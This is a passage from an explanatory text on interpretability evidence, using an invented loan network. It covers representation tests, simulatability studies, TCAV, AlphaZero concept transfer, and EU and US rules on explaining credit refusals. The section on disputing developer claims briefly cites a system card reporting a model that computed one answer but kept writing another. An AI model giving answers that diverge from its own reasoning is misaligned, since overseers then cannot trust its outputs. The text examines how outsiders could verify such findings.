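Separately trained networks often resemble each other, which is puzzling if activity can vary this much. In the linear networks, a solution must be task-specific to resist noise in the weights, but not to perform well on new data or resist noisy inputs. This is because the expected error from noise in the weights grows with the size of the hidden activity and of the outgoing weights. Suppose a small error in the incoming weights raises unit 2 by 0.1. In the rescaled loan network, applicant b's score rises from −1 to 1, and she gets the loan. In the original network, the same error raises her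 score only to −0.8.

The elephants were constructed deliberately, and the theory doesn't address which solutions ordinary training reaches. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual training method, may favour robust solutions. Similarity between trained networks can therefore still be informative, but dissimilarity is poor evidence that they compute different things.

### When activity counts as a representation

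Many researchers, including Lampinen and colleagues, respond to such problems by adopting a practical standard. Activity counts as a representation of a feature if an analyst can reliably decode the feature from it and if changing the activity changes behaviour as predicted. The easy and hard features both meet this standard.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a stricter version with three tests, taken from Harding (2023). The activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activity misrepresent the property. District passes all three tests in the second loan network. When the auditor copies a's activation on unit 2 into b, the network treats b as an applicant from district A.

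In the first loan network, district would pass only the test of information, which is all that the broader definition requires. Baker and colleagues consider both definitions legitimate for different purposes, but point out that the broader one can't be used to identify errors. For example, someone wearing glasses that flip the image receives as much information as before but reaches in the wrong direction.

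The practical standard guards well against calling something a representation when the network doesn't use it, but it can miss representations the network does use. Encrypted activity would fail the decoding test even if the whole computation depended on it. Analysts also tend to use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to test, which favours features that account for a lot of variance. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to searching only under a streetlight. A strong intervention can also mask other contributions, making one mechanism among several look like the only one.

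They recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. If an analyst removed the easy feature from their network, the hard output would still be correct, and she would know she had missed something.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out principles for inferring mechanisms from observations. Every finding depends partly on how the researcher measured it. The choice to explain a behaviour by units, populations or circuits is itself a hypothesis, which evidence from neighbouring levels can test. Like Baker and colleagues, they distinguish the information present in a system from the information it uses. For example, a decoder can identify an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but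 only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

Showing that a part matters does not establish what it does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The silencing seems to have disturbed other regions that produce the song. Researchers should also work out how the parts depend on each other and test which features of the explanation hold across conditions, for example in networks trained from different starting weights.

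Applied to population-level findings, together with the results above, these principles separate five claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim about a property | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Present:** the layer carries it | A decoder that works on new inputs, does better than on untrained copies, and passes controls for memorization and confounds | High accuracy on the training inputs |
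| **Dominant:** it takes up most of the variance | Its share on held-out inputs, with and without scaling, compared with other properties and their interactions | A clear pattern on a plot of two components |
| **Shared:** two networks both carry it | Tests for that property in each network, plus a comparison of their activity with shuffled and untrained baselines | One high similarity score, which another property may explain |
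| **Used:** it affects the behaviour | A change to the activity that alters behaviour as predicted, with matched controls | A decoder, a large share of the variance, or selection by a localizer, as the failed localizers for theory of mind showed |
| **Sufficient:** it accounts for the behaviour without the rest of the layer | The behaviour survives on new inputs when everything else is held at its mean or replaced with activity from other inputs | A large effect when the property is removed, since other parts may be needed too |

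The claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. In the second loan network, district is present and used but not dominant, while income is dominant but doesn't decide any of the four cases. District is also shared with the district-only network, even though the CKA between the two networks is only 0.24.

It is even sufficient for the four decisions. With units 1 and 3 held at their mean of zero, the applicants from district A score 2, those from B score −2, and every decision stays the same. But suppose a new applicant from district B has a much higher income, which gives her an activation of 6 on unit 1. She scores 1 and gets the loan, even though her district alone would predict a refusal.

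## Making a finding readable to people who did not run the analysis

Managers, auditors and applicants can use a finding such as "the model grants loans according to district" only if they can work out what it means for a new case. Researchers can measure this by asking people to predict the model's decisions with and without the finding.

### Testing a finding on its readers

Simulatability is the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs using an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. For example, a refused applicant asks a counterfactual question when she wonders whether a different address would have changed the decision.

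Suppose a reader knows the income and district of the invented applications a to d and has to predict the network's decisions. She would probably expect a lender to approve high earners, which is right for a and d but wrong for b and c. If an auditor correctly tells her that income accounts for 76% of the layer's variance, she will make the same predictions with more confidence. If the auditor instead tells her that the network approves district A and refuses district B, she will predict all four decisions correctly.

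Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is true. If everyone in district B also lived far from the lender's nearest branch, "the network refuses people who live far away" would predict the decisions equally well.

A fair test of whether a finding is readable needs readers who took no part in the analysis, cases they haven't seen, and a comparison group that gets either no finding or an irrelevant one of the same length. The analyst should include plenty of cases where the obvious guess is wrong and ask the readers how confident they are.

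### What different readers need

| Reader | Question | What the finding has to supply (invented loan network) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What will happen if I change this part? | The unit and its side effects: silencing unit 2 makes the network decide by income |
| Auditor | Would I get the same result? | The inputs, the recording details, the baselines and the attempts that failed |
| Regulator | How does this lender compare with others? | A measure that every lender calculates on the same test applications |
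| Affected person | What would have happened to me? | A sentence about her case: "With the same income and an address in district A, you would have got the loan" |

An explanation for the applicant can leave out layers, but the developer needs to know which layer to examine before fixing anything. For regulators, *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the US policy group ARI, recommends that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop standardized disclosures so that companies report what they know about their models' internals in a consistent format. The reports will be comparable only if the companies also use the same test inputs.

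### Do explanations improve people's predictions?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They saw a yes-or-no question, the model's answer and the follow-up. In one pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up was whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, the participants also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

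Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each phase, a gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Among the seven kinds of follow-up question, the largest gain was six points, and accuracy on one kind fell by two. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people understand the model, but their results are much better evidence that the explanations make people feel they understand it.

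The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the follow-up question tested directly, and misled when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the next answer. An analyst should therefore write a finding as a rule that a reader can apply to a new case. "The layer encodes district" isn't such a rule, and many readers will take it to mean that the network uses district, which was false of the first loan network.

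Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's outputs from explanations, and cites earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgments of usefulness. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution. Explanations improved their weaker language-model judge's results by about 31 percentage points and their stronger one's by about 15, but people's by two. The judge and people made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions both answered.

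Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can also predict a classifier's outputs well while ignoring the explanation. They gave four language models explanations of text classifiers, including lists of concepts extracted from the classifiers' activations. The classifier got half of the test inputs wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models that saw only the class names scored above 0.7, and for three of the four models the explanations added little. In one test on occupations, one explanation method described the concept for "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", but both methods got the same average score, 0.712.

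Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another, because an "explanation" that only revealed the real name behind each label beat every genuine method. Poché and colleagues recommend including that explanation as a baseline and testing on many of the classifier's mistakes.

Neither study shows whether people predict a model better after reading a finding about its activations. Hong and Roth tested the model's own written explanations, and Poché and colleagues had no human participants.

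### Testing a model against a concept the reader chooses

A finding is also easier to read if it is about something the reader already cares about. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a way for people with little knowledge of machine learning to test an image model against a concept of their own.

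1. Choose images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a batch of random images. In one test, 30 images per concept were enough.
2. Record both sets at one layer and train a linear decoder to separate them. Its weights form the concept activation vector v, which points toward the concept's examples.
3. For every image x in a class, such as zebras, calculate how fast the model's score for that class rises with a tiny step along v. This is S(x) = g · v, where g lists the slope of the score for each unit.
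4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other random batches, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Kim and colleagues also halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests.

The comparison value is 0.5 because a meaningless direction is as likely to raise the class's score as to lower it. The test changes only the random images from run to run, so a significant result doesn't show that another person's photographs of stripes would give the same answer. With 500 runs, even a very weak effect can be statistically significant, as an average of 0.54 would be if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3.

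In the invented loan network, the slopes are 0.5 for unit 1, 2 for unit 2 and 0 for unit 3. A step along either the income or the district direction raises every approved applicant's score, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 1. An auditor who saw only these scores couldn't tell that district outweighs income. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the slope.

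"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" reports that the concept "female" was highly relevant to a widely used model's "apron" class. The paper also examines a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high score for relevance to grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1. She could connect the finding to a known error and suggest a correction, which is a good sign that the finding was legible.

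Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, shows how the scores can mislead. On artificial images, the score of "red" for a class of striped triangles rose when red and triangles occurred together more often. Scores also varied with the layer and the concept's position in the image.

Kim and colleagues compared their method, TCAV, with saliency maps in a test with a known answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The TCAV scores closely matched the known answer, but the participants never saw them, so the experiment doesn't show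 that people would have read them correctly.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A chess study comes closer to testing whether people can learn from a model's activations. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

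To find a concept, they took a position and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines. They then looked for the direction v with the smallest total of absolute weights such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the layer's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a weaker one. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI solve new positions and if human games didn't already account for it. For themes that chess players already had names for, moving AlphaZero's activations along such a direction helped it solve matching puzzles, which is evidence that it uses directions of this kind.

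Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each phase | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
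| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut reports that performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since these counts imply a value of at least 0.3 across the concepts. A simple test comparing the 8 gains with the 2 losses gives a p-value of 0.11.

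The study had no control group, and nobody tested the players on a concept they hadn't studied, so they may have learned a more general habit of looking for moves that a chess program would play. Schut acknowledges this but doubts that it matters much, because such players already train with chess programs. Teaching each player half of the concepts and testing every player on all of them would settle the question. The study is a promising demonstration that experts can learn to predict a model from examples chosen using its activations, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

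In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did not show the grandmasters names for the concepts. They say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and they describe one only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board.

### What goes wrong in words and pictures

A concept's label often covers more than the examples that produced it. Kim and colleagues made a "CEO" direction from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three all showed pinstripes, so the direction may have represented suits more than running a company. ARI describes a sparse autoencoder feature that researchers labelled "starts with S" but often failed to respond to the word "short". In the loan network, the label "district" for unit 2 is based on only two districts, and nobody knows how the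 unit responds to a third. An analyst should print some of the examples beside the label, then check on new inputs how often the direction responds when it shouldn't and how often it fails to respond when it should.

**Maps.** A flat map of a layer usually has to distort some distances. After scaling, every activation in the loan layer is 1 or −1, and all four applications are exactly 2.83 apart. No flat map can show this, because at most three points on a page can be equally far from one another. If the analyst plots income against district, the applications form a square in which *a* is 2 from *b* and *c* but 2.83 from *d*. A reader would conclude that *a* is more like *b* than like *d*. If she plots district against the interaction, *b* is the farthest from *a*. She can't use PCA to choose between the maps, because all three directions have the same variance.

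Without scaling, the income and district map is much better, and no distance shrinks by more than 11%. The analyst should therefore state the worst distortion below the map and list each input's true nearest neighbours. This matters even more with t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods that try to keep close neighbours together, because the sizes of the clusters on their maps and the gaps between them may mean very little.

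A single percentage means nothing without a description of the applicants tested. Suppose the auditor reports the share of decisions that change when she changes only the district. For the four invented applications, the share is 100%. For four others, two with very high incomes (6 on unit 1) and two with very low ones (−6), it is 0%, because the network approves the first two and refuses the other two wherever they live. Pooling all eight gives 50%, although the network is the same each time. A lender could therefore improve the percentage by testing more people with extreme incomes.

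### A one-page format

Seven headings cover what most readers need. Before publishing the page, the analyst should give it to a few people who have never seen the network and ask them to predict its decisions on new applications. If they do no better than people without the page, she should rewrite it.

| Heading | Finding for the invented loan network |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | For applicants like these four, the network approves district A and refuses district B, whatever their income. |
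| **Inputs** | Four invented applications, one for each combination of high or low income and district A or B. Nothing else varied, and none were held out. |
| **Layer** | The output of the three-unit layer, without scaling. Each unit already averages zero. |
| **Method** | Subtracting the average activations for district B from those for A gives (0, 2, 0), so only unit 2 differs on average. |
| **Baseline** | District accounts for 50% of the variance on the form and 19% in the layer. Setting unit 1 or unit 3 to zero changes no decision. Nobody has tested untrained copies. |
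| **Causal test** | Swapping unit 2's activations between applicants with the same income reverses all four decisions. Setting unit 2 to its mean makes the network decide by income. |
| **Known failures** | The network approves applicants from district B with more than 4 on unit 1 and refuses those from A with less than −4. The high earners tested have 2 and the low earners −2. Nobody has tested a third district, and four applications are too few for a useful significance test. |

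## Using a finding to dispute a decision or a developer's claim

The one-page finding explains why the invented loan network refused applicant b, who has a high income and lives in district B. To get the decision changed, she first has to know that the lender used an automated system. She also needs a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "your address lowered your score" rather than "your score was too low."

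A loan applicant disputing a refusal also needs evidence that the lender's reasons are true, such as the data the lender held about her and a rerun of her application. The reviewer must have the authority to approve the loan, because an employee who can only read out the score can't help her. The lender must also answer by a deadline, since a late approval may come after somebody else has bought the flat she wanted.

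*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) lists explanations, requests for human review and tools for outside scrutiny among the features of a contestable system. The forum overview *Interpretability in ML* treats contestability as a reason to look inside models, because a black box doesn't break down into parts that anyone can challenge. Its ideal is something like an automated theorem prover, whose argument a reader can check line by line. But applicant b can challenge her result without knowing what any unit does, if the lender reruns her application with one entry changed.

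### What the law requires a lender to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 permits them when a contract requires them, when a law authorizes them or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company normally has one month to respond to such requests and can extend that by two more.

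The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she was entitled to more information, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

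She then went to another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it gave her.

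The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a formula or describing every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to explain the system even if it is complex. For a credit profile, a national court may accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the real profile differed from the one the company disclosed, the company has to explain the difference.

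Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that raises this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judgment also held that an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice doesn't decide the dispute itself. The customer therefore still had to wait for the court in Vienna, more than five years after the ruling of October 2019. She had a strong legal right to reasons but no useful deadline for receiving them.

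The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. According to *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer, here the lender, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively.

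Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, it is therefore unclear what the article adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, though the article should still be useful. It probably helps most in cases where a loan officer decides after looking at the network's score, because such a decision may not be "solely" automated. The GDPR covers some of these cases too, because the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

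### Did the 2026 Omnibus postpone Article 86?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

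artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy of the text from before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this general date still stands for provisions without a date of their own. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also concludes that the dates of obligations the Omnibus doesn't address are unchanged. Formally, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

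It is less clear whether applicant b can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because the wording allows arguments both ways. The article covers "high-risk" systems, but Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A lender could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and national authorities, neither of which a lender needs to explain a refusal.

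The revised Article 111(2) could be a bigger obstacle. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would also exempt a lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept an old network unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

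### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less explanation but sets a clearer deadline. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It can't just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the required score. The reasons must be factors it actually considered, but it doesn't have to explain how or why each one counted against the applicant.

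The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. In the invented network, income contributes 0.5 × unit 1 and district contributes 2 × unit 2, and both contributions average zero over the four applications.

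| Applicant refused (invented) | Points from income | Points from district | Reasons to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | −2 | District |
| d | −1 | −2 | District, then income |

This calculation is easy because the network's score is a sum of separate contributions. In a large network, the effect of one factor may depend on the others, and a lender then has to choose a method for dividing the score among the factors. Different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

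| Rule | What an applicant can obtain | Does it require analysis of activations? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Her data, the procedure and principles actually applied to them, and usually human review | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | No |

All three rules require a true explanation, but a lender that has bought a complicated network may not know why the network refused someone. The fastest way to find out is usually to change entries on the application and see whether the decision changes. Internal analysis is useful when those tests give unclear results or when somebody suspects that the official explanation doesn't match what the network does.

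### Applicant b's case

The lender can test the refusal by resubmitting her application with the district changed to A. Her score rises from −1 to 3, and the network approves her. Nothing else on the form changed, so the test proves that her recorded district determined the outcome in her case. The Court of Justice thought this kind of information could be sufficient.

The network also approves applicant d, who has a low income, when his form lists district A, which raises his score from −3 to 1. By this test alone, the two applicants have equally strong complaints.

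When unit 2 is lesioned by setting it to its mean, b scores 1 and d scores −1. The network would therefore have approved b if where applicants live had not affected the score, but it would still have refused d. To get the loan, d would have needed the advantage that the network gives people in district A. If the lender concludes that district should never have counted, it owes b a loan and d at most a new assessment.

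A lesion can also help when the lender has deleted the question about district from the form. Suppose the invented network now infers the district from the branch where someone applied. The original test is impossible because the form has no district entry to change, and the lender might honestly believe it has solved the problem. But a decoder would still find the district in the layer, and swapping unit 2's activations between applicants would still reverse decisions. An auditor who discovered this would know to look for an entry that stands in for district. She could then change the branch on b's form and give b a result that doesn't depend on understanding activations.

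Neither test shows that the lender did anything unlawful. A right to contest a decision doesn't establish which reasons are acceptable, so the applicant needs another basis for her challenge. She might show that the lender recorded the wrong address or broke its own published policy. She might also argue that the lender used district as a proxy for ethnic origin, which is protected under discrimination law.

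That last argument requires data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally restricts. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added through the Omnibus, lets lenders process such data to look for bias if no other data will do. But it doesn't require them to look for bias, and it forbids them to give other parties access to the data, which would make it hard for b's own expert to repeat the analysis on the same records.

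### Why a general finding doesn't settle one decision

Suppose another applicant from district B has a very low income, which gives her an activation of −6 on unit 1. Her score is −5. With an address in district A it would be −1, so the network would still refuse her. The finding that the network favours district A is true, but that preference isn't why the network refused her.

The reverse can also happen. An audit might find that district changes only one decision in a thousand, but b's could be that one. A low overall rate is good evidence about the network, but it can't rule out that district changed the decision she is complaining about.

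The audit may also have tested a different version of the network from the one that refused her, or the network's score may have been only part of the decision. If a separate rule rejects anyone who has changed jobs within six months, the lender could repair unit 2 and still turn her down. Her complaint therefore has to cover the whole decision process as it stood on the date she was refused.

1. Ask whether a person or an automated system took the decision, which version of the network the lender used, what data it held about her and which reasons it relied on.
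2. Ask the lender to keep that version and her original application, then rerun the application unchanged. If the score isn't −1 again, something in the lender's records is wrong.
3. Ask it to rerun the application with only the district changed and disclose both scores as well as both decisions.
4. If the decision changes, ask what the score would have been if the network had ignored district, and how the lender worked that out.
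5. Ask for a review by someone with the authority to approve the loan, and name a date.
6. If the lender claims that the answers are trade secrets, take the complaint to the data protection authority or a court, which can examine the material without publishing it.

Most applicants won't know to ask for all this. A lender could spare them from having to ask by sending the result of the third step with every refusal, since one extra run costs almost nothing.

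### Disputing what a developer claims about a model

Disputes with AI developers are often about a model in general, so general findings are the right kind of evidence. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, increasingly include evidence from activations. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes cases in training in which the model worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing another. A sparse autoencoder feature that the researchers associated with panic and anxiety was active in these cases.

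Someone who accepts that observation could still dispute the label. The feature might respond to distressed words the model had already written, to repeated text or to contradictions. To separate these explanations, an outsider would need to test the feature on new inputs, including calm passages with the same repetition, stories in which a character panics, and long calculations that go well. They would also need to know how often the feature is active in ordinary reasoning and how the researchers chose its label. Showing that the feature affects the model's behaviour would also require a steering or lesion experiment.

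She can't do any of this through an ordinary interface that returns only text, so how much she can check depends on the access she gets.

| Access | What an outsider can test | What she still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether changing an input changes the answer | Every claim about activations |
| Scores or probabilities | How close a decision was, and how much each input moves it | Every claim about activations |
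| Activations for inputs she chooses | Decoders, RDMs and the labels of features or directions | That the activations come from the released model, and any claim about what the model uses |
| Permission to change activations | Lesions, swaps and steering | How the model compares with untrained copies |
| Weights | All of the above, including untrained copies | What the training data contained, and which analyses the developer tried and left out |

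Testing an open model can't settle a dispute about a closed one, because the two may differ. Neel Nanda's team tested Anthropic's J-space findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, and some of the tests failed, but those failures don't show whether Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

The European Commission's AI Office has powers that come closer to compelling internal analysis than any right individuals have. For the systems it supervises directly, it can now order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and retain data and documents. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate with its investigations. An affected person can't order such an investigation, though, and will mainly see the published decision, which leaves out confidential information.

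National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents that the AI Act requires by asking the market surveillance authority. These documents can show what the lender or developer tested, but they won't contain information about the layer's activations if nobody recorded them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators in its operations in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company could examine a model without its weights leaving the company. For this arrangement to be useful in disputes about internal evidence, evaluators need to be able to choose their own inputs, record and change activations in the version that customers use, and publish results that the company dislikes. If they can't publish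 such results, the public will still be relying on the developer's account.

### Simpler tests, chosen inputs and expensive experts

Internal analysis isn't always worth the trouble, even when an outsider can get it. In b's case, someone with access to the scores could have averaged hers for the two districts instead of lesioning unit 2. Her scores of 3 and −1 average 1, and d's scores of 1 and −3 average −1, the same results as setting unit 2 to its mean. The two methods agree because the network adds the effects of income and district, and they could differ in a network that combined those effects in a more complicated way. A complainant should therefore ask for scores first, and for activations only if the scores aren't enough to answer the question.

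Whoever runs an analysis chooses the inputs and the measure, so they can mislead without stating anything false. The lender could make district look unimportant by testing only people with extreme incomes, or by rescaling unit 2 so that district accounts for almost none of the variance.

Both sides should propose inputs and agree on the measure before anyone sees the results. Complainants must follow this rule too, because an expert who searches for a suspicious unit will nearly always find one. In a layer of 4,000 units, about 200 will appear to be related to a meaningless label at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

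The cost of experts is harder to deal with. A bank can pay several to argue about the right baseline for a lesion, but someone disputing a contract worth €10 a month can't reasonably hire one. ARI recommends placing AI experts across government agencies and funding the technical institutions that assess interpretability evidence. This would help if those experts also handled individuals' complaints. The court in Vienna appointed its own expert, so the customer didn't have to rely on one chosen by the company.

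Courts and regulators can also reduce the need for experts by making the lender run the simple test first and explain any change in the result. If changing b's district reverses the decision, the lender has to defend its use of the district. She can argue about whether a lender should refuse people because of where they live without mentioning unit 2.
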